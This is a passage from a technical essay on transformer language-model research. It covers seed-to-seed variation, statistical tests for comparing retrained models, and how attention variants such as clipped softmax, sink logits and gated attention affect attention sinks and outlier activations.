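The seed is a natural first thing to vary, since changing it leaves the design the same. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of such runs. It covers five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and adds nine models to the original at each size, for a total of ten seeds per size. The new seeds changed both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches.

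Benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs. Both were among the ten models of the largest size. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was unusually low. A random sample of three of those ten seeds would have a 47% chance of missing both.

Models with similar accuracy did not always give the same answers. The researchers measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. So even models that differ only in their seed can perform equally well while computing different functions.

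Inside the networks, most individual neurons don't recur. A neuron here is one entry of the vector inside a feed-forward block. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of GPT-2 by recording every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate quite well by chance, so the researchers also looked for the best match after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. They then subtracted the second correlation from the first:

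$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, a cutoff they say has no principled basis. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed it, as did 4.16% of the neurons in GPT2-small.

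The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. For example, one is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Gurnee and colleagues also used patterns in the weights to identify neurons that control how much attention a head gives to the first token, which effectively switches the head on or off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages.

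Attention heads appear to recur more often, though the measure is more lenient. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 models of the same design with different seeds. For each head, they took the highest cosine similarity between its attention weights and those of any head in the same layer of another model, then averaged these scores over the other models. A score of 1 means the same pattern. In one eight-layer design, the average was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was more stable than the heads.

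These scores need careful interpretation because several heads can match the same head in the other model, and Bali and colleagues' score, unlike Gurnee and colleagues', doesn't subtract a chance level. Attention sinks can also inflate Bali and colleagues' score, since two heads that put nearly all their attention on the first token have almost identical attention weights, even if the rest of their attention goes to different tokens.

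Whether a structure counts as recurring across seeds depends on how a researcher describes it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds each of four Pythia sizes. Such heads emerged in all of them at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their location in the network was much less consistent. A description that includes the location, such as "head 3 in layer 2 attends to the previous token", therefore generally doesn't recur, and there is no reason it should, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

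The same problem affects hidden dimensions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two seeds can learn the same features in different directions, so that they match only after rotating one model's hidden states. After retraining, a massive activation may therefore appear in a different dimension, and checking only the original one could miss it. A rotation can also hide an outlier from the measures above. If it spread a value of 1,000 evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the largest entry would be about 32, although the vector's norm would be unchanged.

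There is less evidence on how sinks vary between seeds, but they varied widely in one experiment. Rizwan and colleagues trained a softmax model of about a million parameters on an artificial retrieval task with three seeds, and the sink masses were 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. The mean is 0.316, but its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.81, so three runs give only a very rough estimate of the mean.

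This probably overstates the variation in large language models. The model trained for only 1,500 steps and found the right value 32% of the time, compared with 25% for picking a value from the text at random. Sinks form only after a certain amount of training, so the second seed might have been slower to form one. But most researchers can retrain only small models many times, and a single run of a small model can be badly misleading. The same group chose how random to make its training texts by comparing single runs, which had sink masses of 0.095 and 0.438. The three seeds of the final setup differed by more than that.

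### What a change of seed can settle

If the structure returns with every new seed, the conclusion depends on how many seeds there are. Suppose a share $q$ of good runs lacks the structure. The chance that $n$ independent runs all have it is $(1-q)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the runs leave plausible:

| Seeds, all with the structure | Largest plausible share without it |
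|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |

Even 50 seeds leave every other setup untested, but they do show how much the measures vary when the design stays the same.

### Pairing the seeds

Part of the variation between seeds affects the original and the changed setup alike. A seed might happen to put easier texts near the end of training, for instance. Researchers can remove this shared part by training both setups with the same seeds and comparing them pair by pair:

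$$d_i = L_i^{\text{changed}} - L_i^{\text{original}}$$

where $L_i$ is the final loss with seed $i$. With $n$ pairs, the mean difference $\bar d$ has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

Wang used this design, with each seed fixing both the starting weights and the order of the batches. One of the changes, a learned extra entry in the softmax denominator, lowered the loss of models with 50 million parameters by 0.0070, 0.0061 and 0.0072 nats in the three pairs, a mean of 0.0068 with a standard error of 0.0003. Treating the six runs as unrelated would have given a standard error of about 0.0015. Pairing helped less at 350 million parameters, where it reduced the standard error only from 0.0095 to 0.0084.

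When running several seeds per setup takes too much compute, researchers can run several seeds of the baseline only. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, did this for most of the 19 changes they tested in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Three seeds of the baseline had an average benchmark score of 0.4829 with a standard deviation of 0.0021. They flagged a changed model if its score was more than two standard deviations from the baseline average.

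Two standard deviations is too low a threshold here, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. A t-test that accounts for this would require a single new run to be about five standard deviations from the baseline mean, and none of the single-run improvements were that large. For two of the changes, Zhao and colleagues also trained three seeds, and those comparisons gave better evidence of a real improvement.

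### Testing for equal performance

Seven of the 19 changes fell within two standard deviations of the baseline. This doesn't show that these models perform as well as the baseline, because a test for a difference can miss a real one when the runs are too few and too noisy. If this result counted as evidence of equality, fewer and noisier runs would make a match more likely.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a margin $m$, the largest loss in performance that would still count as none. The starting assumption is that the changed setup is worse by at least $m$, and the data have to rule this out. A changed model that performs better is no problem for counterfactual retraining, so a one-sided test is enough. With $n$ pairs, the upper 95% bound on the true difference is

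$$U = \bar d + t_{0.95,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the changed setup passes if $U < m$. The factor $t_{0.95,\,n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is large when there are few pairs. To show that the performance is neither worse nor better, the researcher would also check that the corresponding lower bound is above $-m$.

Take an invented example with three pairs, whose differences are 0.002, −0.001 and 0.003 nats.

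1. The mean difference is 0.00133.
2. The standard deviation is 0.00208, so the standard error is $0.00208/\sqrt{3} = 0.00120$.
3. For three pairs, the factor is 2.920.
4. The upper bound is $0.00133 + 2.920 \times 0.00120 = 0.0048$.

The changed setup passes with a margin of 0.005 but fails with a margin of 0.003. A test for a difference would not be significant in either case, since the mean is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

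The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the data, because anyone who already knows that the bound is 0.0048 can choose a margin that makes the setup pass or fail. One way to choose the margin is to compare it with an improvement that people would consider worth extra training. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues doubled their baseline's training tokens, its perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5, a drop in loss of about 0.06 nats. A margin of 0.005 is roughly a twelfth of that.

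A margin stated as a percentage of the loss can be misleading, and benchmark scores need a separate margin. Zhao and colleagues found two changes to attention that raised the loss by only 2.4% and 3.0% but lowered benchmark scores by 16 and 6 points. At a loss of 2.5 nats, a rise of 2.4% is 0.06 nats, about the same size as the reduction from that doubling of the data.

The measure of the structure also needs limits set in advance. For tests of large released models, Rizwan and colleagues decided beforehand that a sink mass below 0.05 at every length would count as fixed, one above 0.20 at any length would count as not fixed, and anything in between would be inconclusive. The middle range removes the temptation to argue an unclear result either way.

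Three seeds were too few to settle whether the extra entry in the softmax denominator affects the loss of Wang's largest models. At 350 million parameters, it lowered the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 nats. The mean improvement is 0.0103 with a standard error of 0.0084, which isn't statistically significant. But the models haven't been shown to perform equally either. If the improvement is written as a negative difference, the upper bound on the difference is $-0.0103 + 2.920 \times 0.0084 = 0.014$. The changed setup had a lower loss with every seed, but it would still fail a test with a margin of 0.005, or even 0.01, because one seed differs so much from the other two.

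More seeds would lower the upper bound, but slowly. If the differences kept varying this much and averaged exactly zero, getting the bound below 0.005 would take about 25 pairs of runs. At 29 to 47 hours per run, those 50 runs would take two to three months on the single graphics card that Wang used.

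## Replacing the softmax in attention

A change is most informative when it removes one specific cause that might make the structure form. Replacing attention entirely might also get rid of outliers, but nobody could tell which of the many differences was responsible. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) wanted language models that still work when stored in 8-bit numbers. They first worked out why outliers might form, then changed only the part of the softmax they suspected of causing them.

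### From a no-op to an outlier

They began with BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words and lets every token attend to every other. More than 97% of the outliers in two of its late feed-forward blocks were at full stops, commas and the token that separates two passages. The hidden dimension with the most outliers corresponded to a head that put almost all of its attention on those same tokens. Those tokens' value vectors were small, so the head had almost no effect. In an image model, which treats small square patches of a picture as tokens, most outliers were at uninformative patches such as background, and a head in the next layer attended mainly to those patches.

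Their hypothesis links the no-op to the outliers in four steps.

1. For some tokens, a head does best by adding nothing. It therefore puts nearly all of its attention on a few common tokens whose value vectors training can make small.
2. The other tokens then need weights close to zero. The ratio of two softmax weights is $e$ to the power of the difference between their scores, so a weight of exactly zero would take an infinite difference. In a text of 128 tokens, the sink's score must exceed the others by 9.4 to bring their combined weight down to 1%, and by 11.8 to bring it down to 0.1%.
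3. The scores depend on normalized hidden states, so a token can stand out only if a few of its entries dominate the rest. In a vector with 768 entries, as in BERT, an entry of 10 among entries of size 1 comes out of normalization at about 9.4, and an entry of 100 at about 26.7. The feed-forward block before the attention layer has to produce that large entry.
4. A softmax weight never reaches zero, so its gradient never quite vanishes either. Training keeps pushing the scores apart, and the outliers grow the longer it lasts.

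Step 3 explains moderate outliers better than extreme ones. Normalization caps any entry at $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7, so making an entry larger has little effect once it is 100 times the size of the others. But the hypothesis does predict that the outliers should not form if a head could add nothing while its scores stayed moderate.

### Clipping the softmax

To test this, Bondarenko and colleagues replaced the softmax with a clipped version:

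$$a = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\cdot \mathrm{softmax}(s) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0$$

This stretches the weights from the range [0, 1] to the range [$\gamma$, $\zeta$], then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, every softmax weight below 0.029 becomes exactly zero. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\zeta = 1.03$, every weight above 0.971 becomes exactly one. No gradient flows through a clipped weight, which also stops the growth in step 4.

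They trained BERT from scratch with each setting, using two seeds, and measured outliers at the output of the attention layers.

| Clipping allows | $\gamma$ | $\zeta$ | Perplexity | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary softmax) | 0 | 1 | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| Exact ones | 0 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 741 | 1,707 | 1,469 |
| Exact zeros | −0.03 | 1 | 4.41 | 20 | 80 | 4.55 |
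| Both | −0.03 | 1.03 | 4.43 | 22 | 73 | 4.56 |

The row with exact ones is the control. Without it, the drop from 735 to 20 could have come from the blocked gradients, or from almost any disturbance of the softmax. The control uses the same formula, stretches the weights by the same amount and blocks the gradient of every weight it clips, but it does not make it easier for a head to add nothing. The control's largest activation did not fall. Its kurtosis fell, but that result is unreliable because the standard deviation between the two seeds was 1,249.

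The control leaves one ambiguity, because clipping at zero allows both exact zeros and weights that sum to less than one. If 128 tokens have equal scores, each gets a softmax weight of 0.0078. This is below the cutoff of 0.029, so every weight becomes zero and the head can switch off without a sink. For $T$ tokens with equal scores, all the weights become zero when $\gamma \le -1/(T-1)$, which is −0.0079 here.

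A finer series of BERT runs suggests that being able to switch a head off when its scores are equal matters more than being able to produce exact zeros. At $\gamma = -0.003$, a weight can reach zero only if the scores differ considerably, and the largest activation was still 688. It fell to 407 at $-0.005$, 198 at $-0.01$ and 39 at $-0.015$. Most of the fall occurred around the value of $\gamma$ at which equal scores begin to switch the head off.

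The image model's results fit the hypothesis less well. In shorter training runs, the largest activation was 426 with ordinary softmax, between 377 and 420 when the softmax could output exact ones, and 99 with $\gamma = -0.003$. This agrees with the BERT results. But at $\gamma = -0.01$, which turns more weights into zeros, the largest activation was 391, which the hypothesis does not explain.

### Two changes at once

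Bondarenko and colleagues also tried an early form of gate. A small network $G$ looks at a token's hidden state $x_i$ and computes a multiplier for the head's output:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(G(x_i)) \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. If the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

They tested both replacements on OPT-125M, a small GPT-style model, and on an image model with 22 million parameters. The main results look impressive, but they do not compare like with like. The OPT and image models with new attention also had a change to their normalization, while the ordinary ones they were compared with did not. In OPT, the change was weight decay on the learned scales of the normalization steps. In the image model, it was an extra normalization step right after the patches become vectors.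 The paper's appendix contains the missing runs:

| Model | Normalization change | Attention | Performance | Largest activation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | No | Softmax | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 |
| OPT | No | Gated | 15.50 | 36 | 59 |
| OPT | Yes | Softmax | 15.96 | 88 | 2,080 |
| OPT | Yes | Clipped | 16.29 | 63 | 19,728 |
| OPT | Yes | Gated | 15.55 | 9 | 19 |
| Image | No | Softmax | 80.75% | 359 | 1,018 |
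| Image | No | Clipped | 80.24% | 69 | 26 |
| Image | No | Gated | 80.32% | 88 | 28 |
| Image | Yes | Softmax | 80.98% | 81 | 25 |
| Image | Yes | Clipped | 80.89% | 74 | 23 |
| Image | Yes | Gated | 81.01% | 80 | 20 |

Performance means perplexity for OPT and accuracy for the image model. In the image model, the extra normalization alone removes most of the outlier, and neither softmax replacement reduces it much further. The clipped softmax in that comparison used $\gamma = -0.0001$, which makes it barely different from ordinary softmax. Without the extra normalization, both replacements shrink the outliers but lower accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on the settings.

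In OPT, the gate works with or without the normalization change, and perplexity improves. Clipped softmax does worse than ordinary softmax, with higher perplexity and nine times the kurtosis, although the largest activation falls somewhat.

The gate also had weaknesses. In BERT, the best version reduced the largest activation to 39, but simpler versions left it between 71 and 177. Gates that started almost fully open hardly changed the outliers, while those that started nearly closed hurt performance badly. In an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the gate cut the largest activation from 428 to 67 but raised perplexity slightly, from 12.13 to 12.21. Developers have since put gates into much larger models.

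### Better perplexity, worse fine-tuning

BERT with clipped softmax had small outliers and a better perplexity than the original, but it did worse after fine-tuning, so it is a less clean counterexample than it seemed. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a specific task, which is how people mostly use BERT. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, fine-tuned both versions on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The average score was 81.7 with ordinary softmax and 68.1 with the clipped version.

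They attribute this to the length of the texts. The effect of clipping depends on how many tokens share the attention, and BERT's initial training always used 128. With $\gamma = -0.025$, equal scores over 128 tokens give a total weight of zero. Over 20 tokens, each softmax weight is 0.05, which clipping reduces to 0.026, for a total of 0.525. A head that had learned to switch off by spreading its attention evenly would therefore keep about half of the usual total weight of 1 in a text that short.

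Liao and Monz then adjusted $\gamma$ to the length of each text, which raised the GLUE average only to 73.8. Text length is probably part of the explanation, but a large gap remains. Clipped BERT is therefore a counterexample only if a low training loss is enough to make a model good.

Length may also explain clipping's failure in OPT, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The tenth token can attend to only ten tokens, but Bondarenko and colleagues set $\gamma$ for texts of 512. At their value of −12/512, equal scores switch a head off only from the 44th token onwards. With $\gamma$ adjusted to each token's position, perplexity was 15.86, about the same as with ordinary softmax, but the largest activation was 241. This version therefore kept most of the outlier, and the gate remains the better counterexample for OPT.

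### Attention weights that need not sum to one

Other researchers have changed the attention formula more directly. These are the main alternatives, where $s_{ij}$ is the score between token $i$ and token $j$:

| Attention | Weight on token $j$ | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$ | 1 |
| Sigmoid | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(s_{ij})$ | From 0 up to the number of tokens |
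| Normalized sigmoid | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(s_{ij}) / \sum_m \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_{im})$ | 1 |
| ReLU | $\max(0, s_{ij})$, sometimes rescaled | 0 or more |
| Softmax plus one | $e^{s_{ij}} / (1 + \sum_m e^{s_{im}})$ | Between 0 and 1 |
| Learned sink logit | $e^{s_{ij}} / (e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}})$ | Between 0 and 1 |

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports sink-free language models that used sigmoid attention or other variants. At 60 million parameters, the softmax model had a sink ratio of 18.2% and a loss of 3.73, while the sigmoid model had a sink ratio of 0.4% and a loss of 3.70. The researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their sum before computing the ratio, so small weights alone don't explain the low ratio.

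As a control, the normalized sigmoid keeps the sigmoid but makes the weights sum to one again. The sinks came back, with a sink ratio of 30.2% and a loss of 3.74. This suggests that the fixed sum causes the sinks, rather than the exponential in the softmax. The unnormalized sigmoid's sink ratio also stayed low across training settings, never exceeding 0.81% in six combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

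The counterexample is weaker at a billion parameters. Sigmoid attention lowered the sink ratio from 45.1% to 2.5% and prevented massive activations, but it raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10. That gap of 0.03 nats exceeds a margin of 0.005 or 0.01, so whether the sigmoid model counts as good at this size depends on the margin.

### ReLU attention and a change of optimizer

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) tested ReLU attention on an artificial language with 64 characters. Usually, the probabilities for the next character depend on the current one and come from a table estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeats the one two places back, so "ht" is always followed by "h".

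A softmax model with one layer and one head learned to use the head only for this copying. Everywhere else, the feed-forward block made the prediction while the head attended to the start token, whose value vector shrank. Guo and colleagues found a similar head in Llama 2 7B. It attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on code, and zeroing its output did far more harm on code.

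They attribute the sink to a feedback loop. When the start token has a small value vector, attention to it does little harm, so training raises its attention score. As the token receives more attention, any remaining value disturbs the prediction more, so training shrinks the value further. They prove, in a simplified version of the model, that if the value is small and constant, the score grows with the logarithm of training time.

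ReLU attention breaks this loop because a head can give every token a weight of exactly zero. In the retrained one-layer model, attention to the start token stayed at zero and the token's value vector did not shrink. The model still reached the best possible loss within 200 steps.

Even with softmax, a sink is not strictly necessary in the simplified model. Guo and colleagues prove that the start token's value can cancel out what the other tokens contribute, without increasing the loss. This works because the simplification fixes how often each character occurs in the text, whereas Ran-Milo's proof that sinks are necessary covers inputs that make such cancellation impossible. Training on this language still produced sinks.

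In models with three layers, the start token's hidden state also became very large. The researchers replaced Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not. The hidden state stayed at an ordinary size, but the sink remained. ReLU attention removed both. So in this task the sink depends on the softmax, and the large hidden state depends on both the softmax and Adam. Guo and colleagues did not retrain a large language model with either change, so the evidence that they would work there is indirect.

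### Giving softmax somewhere else to put its weight

A smaller change keeps the softmax but adds a term to its denominator. Wang traces the idea to Evan Miller, who in 2023 proposed adding 1. Adding 1 is equivalent to including an extra key that belongs to no token and whose score and value are always zero. Wang calls it a phantom key.

Softmax plus one doesn't make small attention weights easier to reach. If 128 tokens have equal scores, those scores must fall to about −9.4 before the tokens' total weight drops to 1%. An ordinary sink needs the same gap between its score and theirs. But the phantom key, whose score is fixed at 0, doesn't come from a hidden state, so no token has to develop outliers to stand out.

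In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters using either ordinary softmax or softmax plus one. The first token received 46% of all attention with ordinary softmax but only 4% with softmax plus one, and performance was unchanged. Outliers in the hidden states persisted, however, and Kaul and colleagues attribute them mainly to the optimizer. This agrees with the earlier GPT-2 model whose extra key and value were fixed at zero, which is equivalent to softmax plus one.

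Kaul and colleagues also kept the ordinary softmax in one model but let the first ten tokens all attend to one another. The sink moved to the fifth token. The usual rule against attending to later tokens therefore helps explain why the sink is at the first token, but not why a sink forms.

A learned key has a larger effect than a fixed one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested a model in which each head had an extra learned key whose value vector was zero. Sinks on the first token vanished, massive activations did not form, and the extra key became a sink in 73% of heads. The loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the standard model. In a control that added a learned value but no key, 17.5% of heads still had a sink on the first token.

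They then gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value vector. When its length was 20, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 25.9% again had a sink on the first token. The loss was still 3.71. This strongly supports the no-op hypothesis, because the extra key replaced the first token as a sink only when attending to the extra key added little to the head's output.

In the learned sink logit, used in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, each head learns a single number $b$, and $e^b$ replaces the 1 that softmax plus one adds to the denominator. In Wang's 2026 experiments with models of 10 million parameters, softmax plus one lowered the loss by 0.0160 nats and the learned logit by 0.0185, with standard errors of about 0.003. A learned extra token at the start of the text, whose value vector need not be zero, lowered it by 0.0025, which is within the noise.

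Wang also found that in a model with 124 million parameters, the sink logit reduced the first token's share of attention from 6.0% to 0.5%, and the first token's value vector returned to an ordinary length. But the phantom key took 31% of all attention, and its share grew with model size, from 12% at 10 million parameters to 54% at 350 million. The sink logit thus removes the sink from the text but keeps the no-op, which the heads use heavily.

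Adding a sink logit can make a model more robust to interference. Wang added interference to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors in the 124-million-parameter models. At a moderate dose, the loss rose by 0.110 nats in the standard model but by only 0.021 nats in the sink-logit model, which paid less attention to the corrupted vectors.

The same pattern holds in GPT-OSS-20B, a released model with about 20 billion parameters. In the half of its layers that attend only to nearby tokens, the phantom key takes 48% of the attention and the first token 0.3%. In the other twelve layers, the phantom key takes 34%, but six of them still give the first token between 9% and 17%. The first token's value vector there is 1.1 to 2.9 times the usual length, so these heads are probably reading something from it. GPT-OSS still has outlier dimensions. It shows that sink logits work at this size,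 but it doesn't show how they affect performance, because no ordinary softmax version was trained in the same way.

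## Adding a gate to attention

Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) tried their gate only on small models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 30 variants of much larger models. Many of the variants change only one property of the gate, so comparing them shows which properties the gate needs to remove the sink.

Most of the runs used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. Each of its feed-forward blocks contains 128 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only 8 of them, so a token uses about 2.5 billion of the parameters. Each variant of this model was trained on 400 billion tokens. Other runs used ordinary "dense" models with 1.7 billion parameters, some of them trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

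### Where to put the gate

The most successful gate acts on the output of each head, before a matrix $W_O$ combines the heads:

$$o_i' = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g x_i) \odot o_i, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalized hidden state of token $i$, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each of the 128 entries in a head's output has its own gate value. A version with fewer parameters uses a single value per head, which scales the whole output.

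Qiu and colleagues tried the gate in five places. The model without a gate had a perplexity of 6.026. Gates on the keys and on the combined output after $W_O$ made almost no difference (6.016 and 6.017), and a gate on the queries helped slightly (5.981). Gating the values lowered perplexity to 5.820, and gating the heads' outputs lowered it to 5.761.

The gate adds parameters, which could have explained the improvement. So the group also trained models without gates that had extra parameters elsewhere:

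| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| More keys and values | 50 million | 5.979 |
| More query heads | 201 million | 5.953 |
| Four more experts per block | 400 million | 5.964 |
| Gate on every entry of the heads' outputs | 201 million | 5.761 |
| One gate value per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 |

The gate with one value per head reduced perplexity by 0.234, more than three times the reduction from any of the larger ungated models, while adding only a tiny fraction as many parameters. The added parameters are therefore a poor explanation for the improvement.

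### Which property removes the sink

For seven of the models, the group also measured the average share of attention on the first token and the largest activation, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On every entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
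| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, kept above one half | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The best gate removed most of the sink. In the paper's example layer, the first token's share fell from 83% to 4%. The average of 4.8% is still well above an even share, which would be about 0.2% for the 4,096-token texts used in training.

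The gate in the last row is the most useful control. It has the same position, inputs and number of parameters as the best gate, but its formula is $0.5 + 0.5\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g x_i)$, so it can never fall below one half. The sink hardly changed with this gate. Extra parameters and a multiplication at this point in the network therefore aren't enough to remove the sink, and the gate also has to be able to come close to zero.

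A gate that is the same for every input can shut a head down permanently by coming close to zero, but it can't switch the head off for one token and on for the next. With this gate, attention to the first token fell only to 36.4%.

The shared gate responds to the current token but gives all the heads the same values. Qiu and colleagues list it as adding 201 million parameters, the same number as the best gate, yet the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Heads evidently need to switch off at different tokens.

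The row for the value gate is harder to interpret because this gate differs from the output gate in two ways. First, a value gate depends on the token that a head reads from, while an output gate depends on the token doing the reading. A value gate therefore can't pass a value to one later token and block it for another. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the gate has to depend on the reading token. Second, the model's 32 query heads share only four sets of values, so each value gate serves eight heads, which could account for part of the remaining sink. The group also trained a value gate with a separate number for each query head, which reached a perplexity of 5.808, but the comparison of sinks doesn't include it.

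The value gate shows that massive activations can shrink while much of the sink stays. It cut the largest activation by 88%, almost as much as the gate with one value per head, but left about four times as much attention on the first token as that gate did. The same thing happened in the 7-billion-parameter model with a different normalization.

Across the six gated models, a lower mean gate value always goes with a weaker sink and smaller activations. Qiu and colleagues attribute the effect to "sparsity", meaning that most gate values are close to zero. However, the mean is an imperfect measure of how often heads switch off, because $W_O$ can grow fivefold and exactly undo a gate that always has the value 0.2. The last row avoids this problem because its gate can vary by at most a factor of two, so no rescaling by $W_O$ would let it switch a head off.

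### Why the performance improved

The best gate improved performance, but the table gives only limited evidence that sinks were harming the original model.

The best gate lowered perplexity by $6.026 - 5.761 = 0.265$. The gate kept above one half lowered it by $6.026 - 5.900 = 0.126$, or 48% as much, but reduced attention to the first token by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 41.9 for the best gate. So almost half of the improvement is possible with the sink nearly intact. Whether the other 0.139 came from losing the sink, from the best gate's ability to filter a head's output more strongly, or from both can't be determined from these runs.

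Qiu and colleagues explain the part of the gain that doesn't involve sinks by a limitation of ordinary attention. In a single head, the value matrix $W_V$ and that head's part of $W_O$ act one after the other with nothing but a weighted sum in between:

$$\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j\, (W_V W_O)$$

The two matrices therefore amount to one linear map, whose rank is at most 128 because everything passes through the head's 128 entries. A nonlinear step between them lets the head compute functions that a single linear map can't. This would explain why gates on the values and on the heads' outputs help, since both lie between the matrices, while a gate after $W_O$ has almost no effect.

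Other nonlinear steps at the same point also helped. Applying the SiLU function, a smooth relative of ReLU, to the heads' outputs lowered perplexity by 0.051. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output lowered it by 0.179, about two thirds of the best gate's gain, with almost no new parameters. RMSNorm gives a head's output roughly the same length at every token, which should make it hard for the head to add nothing at particular tokens, with or without a sink. Measuring the sinks in this model would therefore be a good test of the no-op explanation, but the paper reports only the model's performance.

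The input-independent gate doesn't fit the explanation. It multiplies each entry by a constant, which is a linear operation that $W_O$ can absorb, so the gated model can compute exactly the same functions as the model without a gate. Nonlinearity therefore can't be why this gate lowered perplexity by 0.109, although Qiu and colleagues suggest it as the likely reason. Any real difference between the two models must come from training. For instance, the gate starts at one half, which initially halves the output of every head. Chance may also have contributed, since the paper doesn't report how much perplexity varies between seeds. The gate reduced the first token's share of attention by 10 percentage points and more than halved the largest activation without adding any new functions, so moderate changes in a sink are weak evidence about what an architecture requires.

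### Training stability

The gate also changed which training settings work. In the dense models, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's parameters, so the two models in each pair below are the same size. The learning rate sets how large the optimizer's steps are.

| Layers | Training tokens | Peak learning rate | Perplexity without gate | Perplexity with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
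| 28 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.499 | 7.404 |
| 28 | 3.5 trillion | 0.0045 | 6.180 | 6.130 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0080 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0080 | Training failed | 7.078 |

The gate nearly eliminated sudden spikes in the loss, and the gated models tolerated learning rates at which the ungated models did badly or failed.

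The choice of learning rate can distort any comparison of retrained models. At a learning rate of 0.008, the two 48-layer models trained on 400 billion tokens differ by 0.227 nats. When each model uses the better of its two learning rates, the gap is only 0.018 nats. Most of the larger gap comes from a learning rate that doesn't suit the ordinary model. A researcher who reuses the original's hyperparameters for a changed setup can make the opposite mistake and reject a good counterexample because it needed different hyperparameters.

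Qiu and colleagues suggest that gated models may train more stably because they have smaller activations. Larger numbers have larger rounding errors in the 16-bit format used for training. Adding a normalization step after each block, which also removes massive activations, let the ordinary model train at the high learning rate and reach a perplexity of 7.407. But when they clipped the output of every block to between −300 and 300, or −100 and 100, training still failed to converge. Large values in the residual stream therefore can't fully explain the instability.

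### Longer texts

The largest difference appeared on texts longer than those used in training. The group took the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,768 tokens. They then stretched the range to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales how the model encodes positions and that they applied without more training. These are scores on RULER, a set of tests of how well models use long texts:

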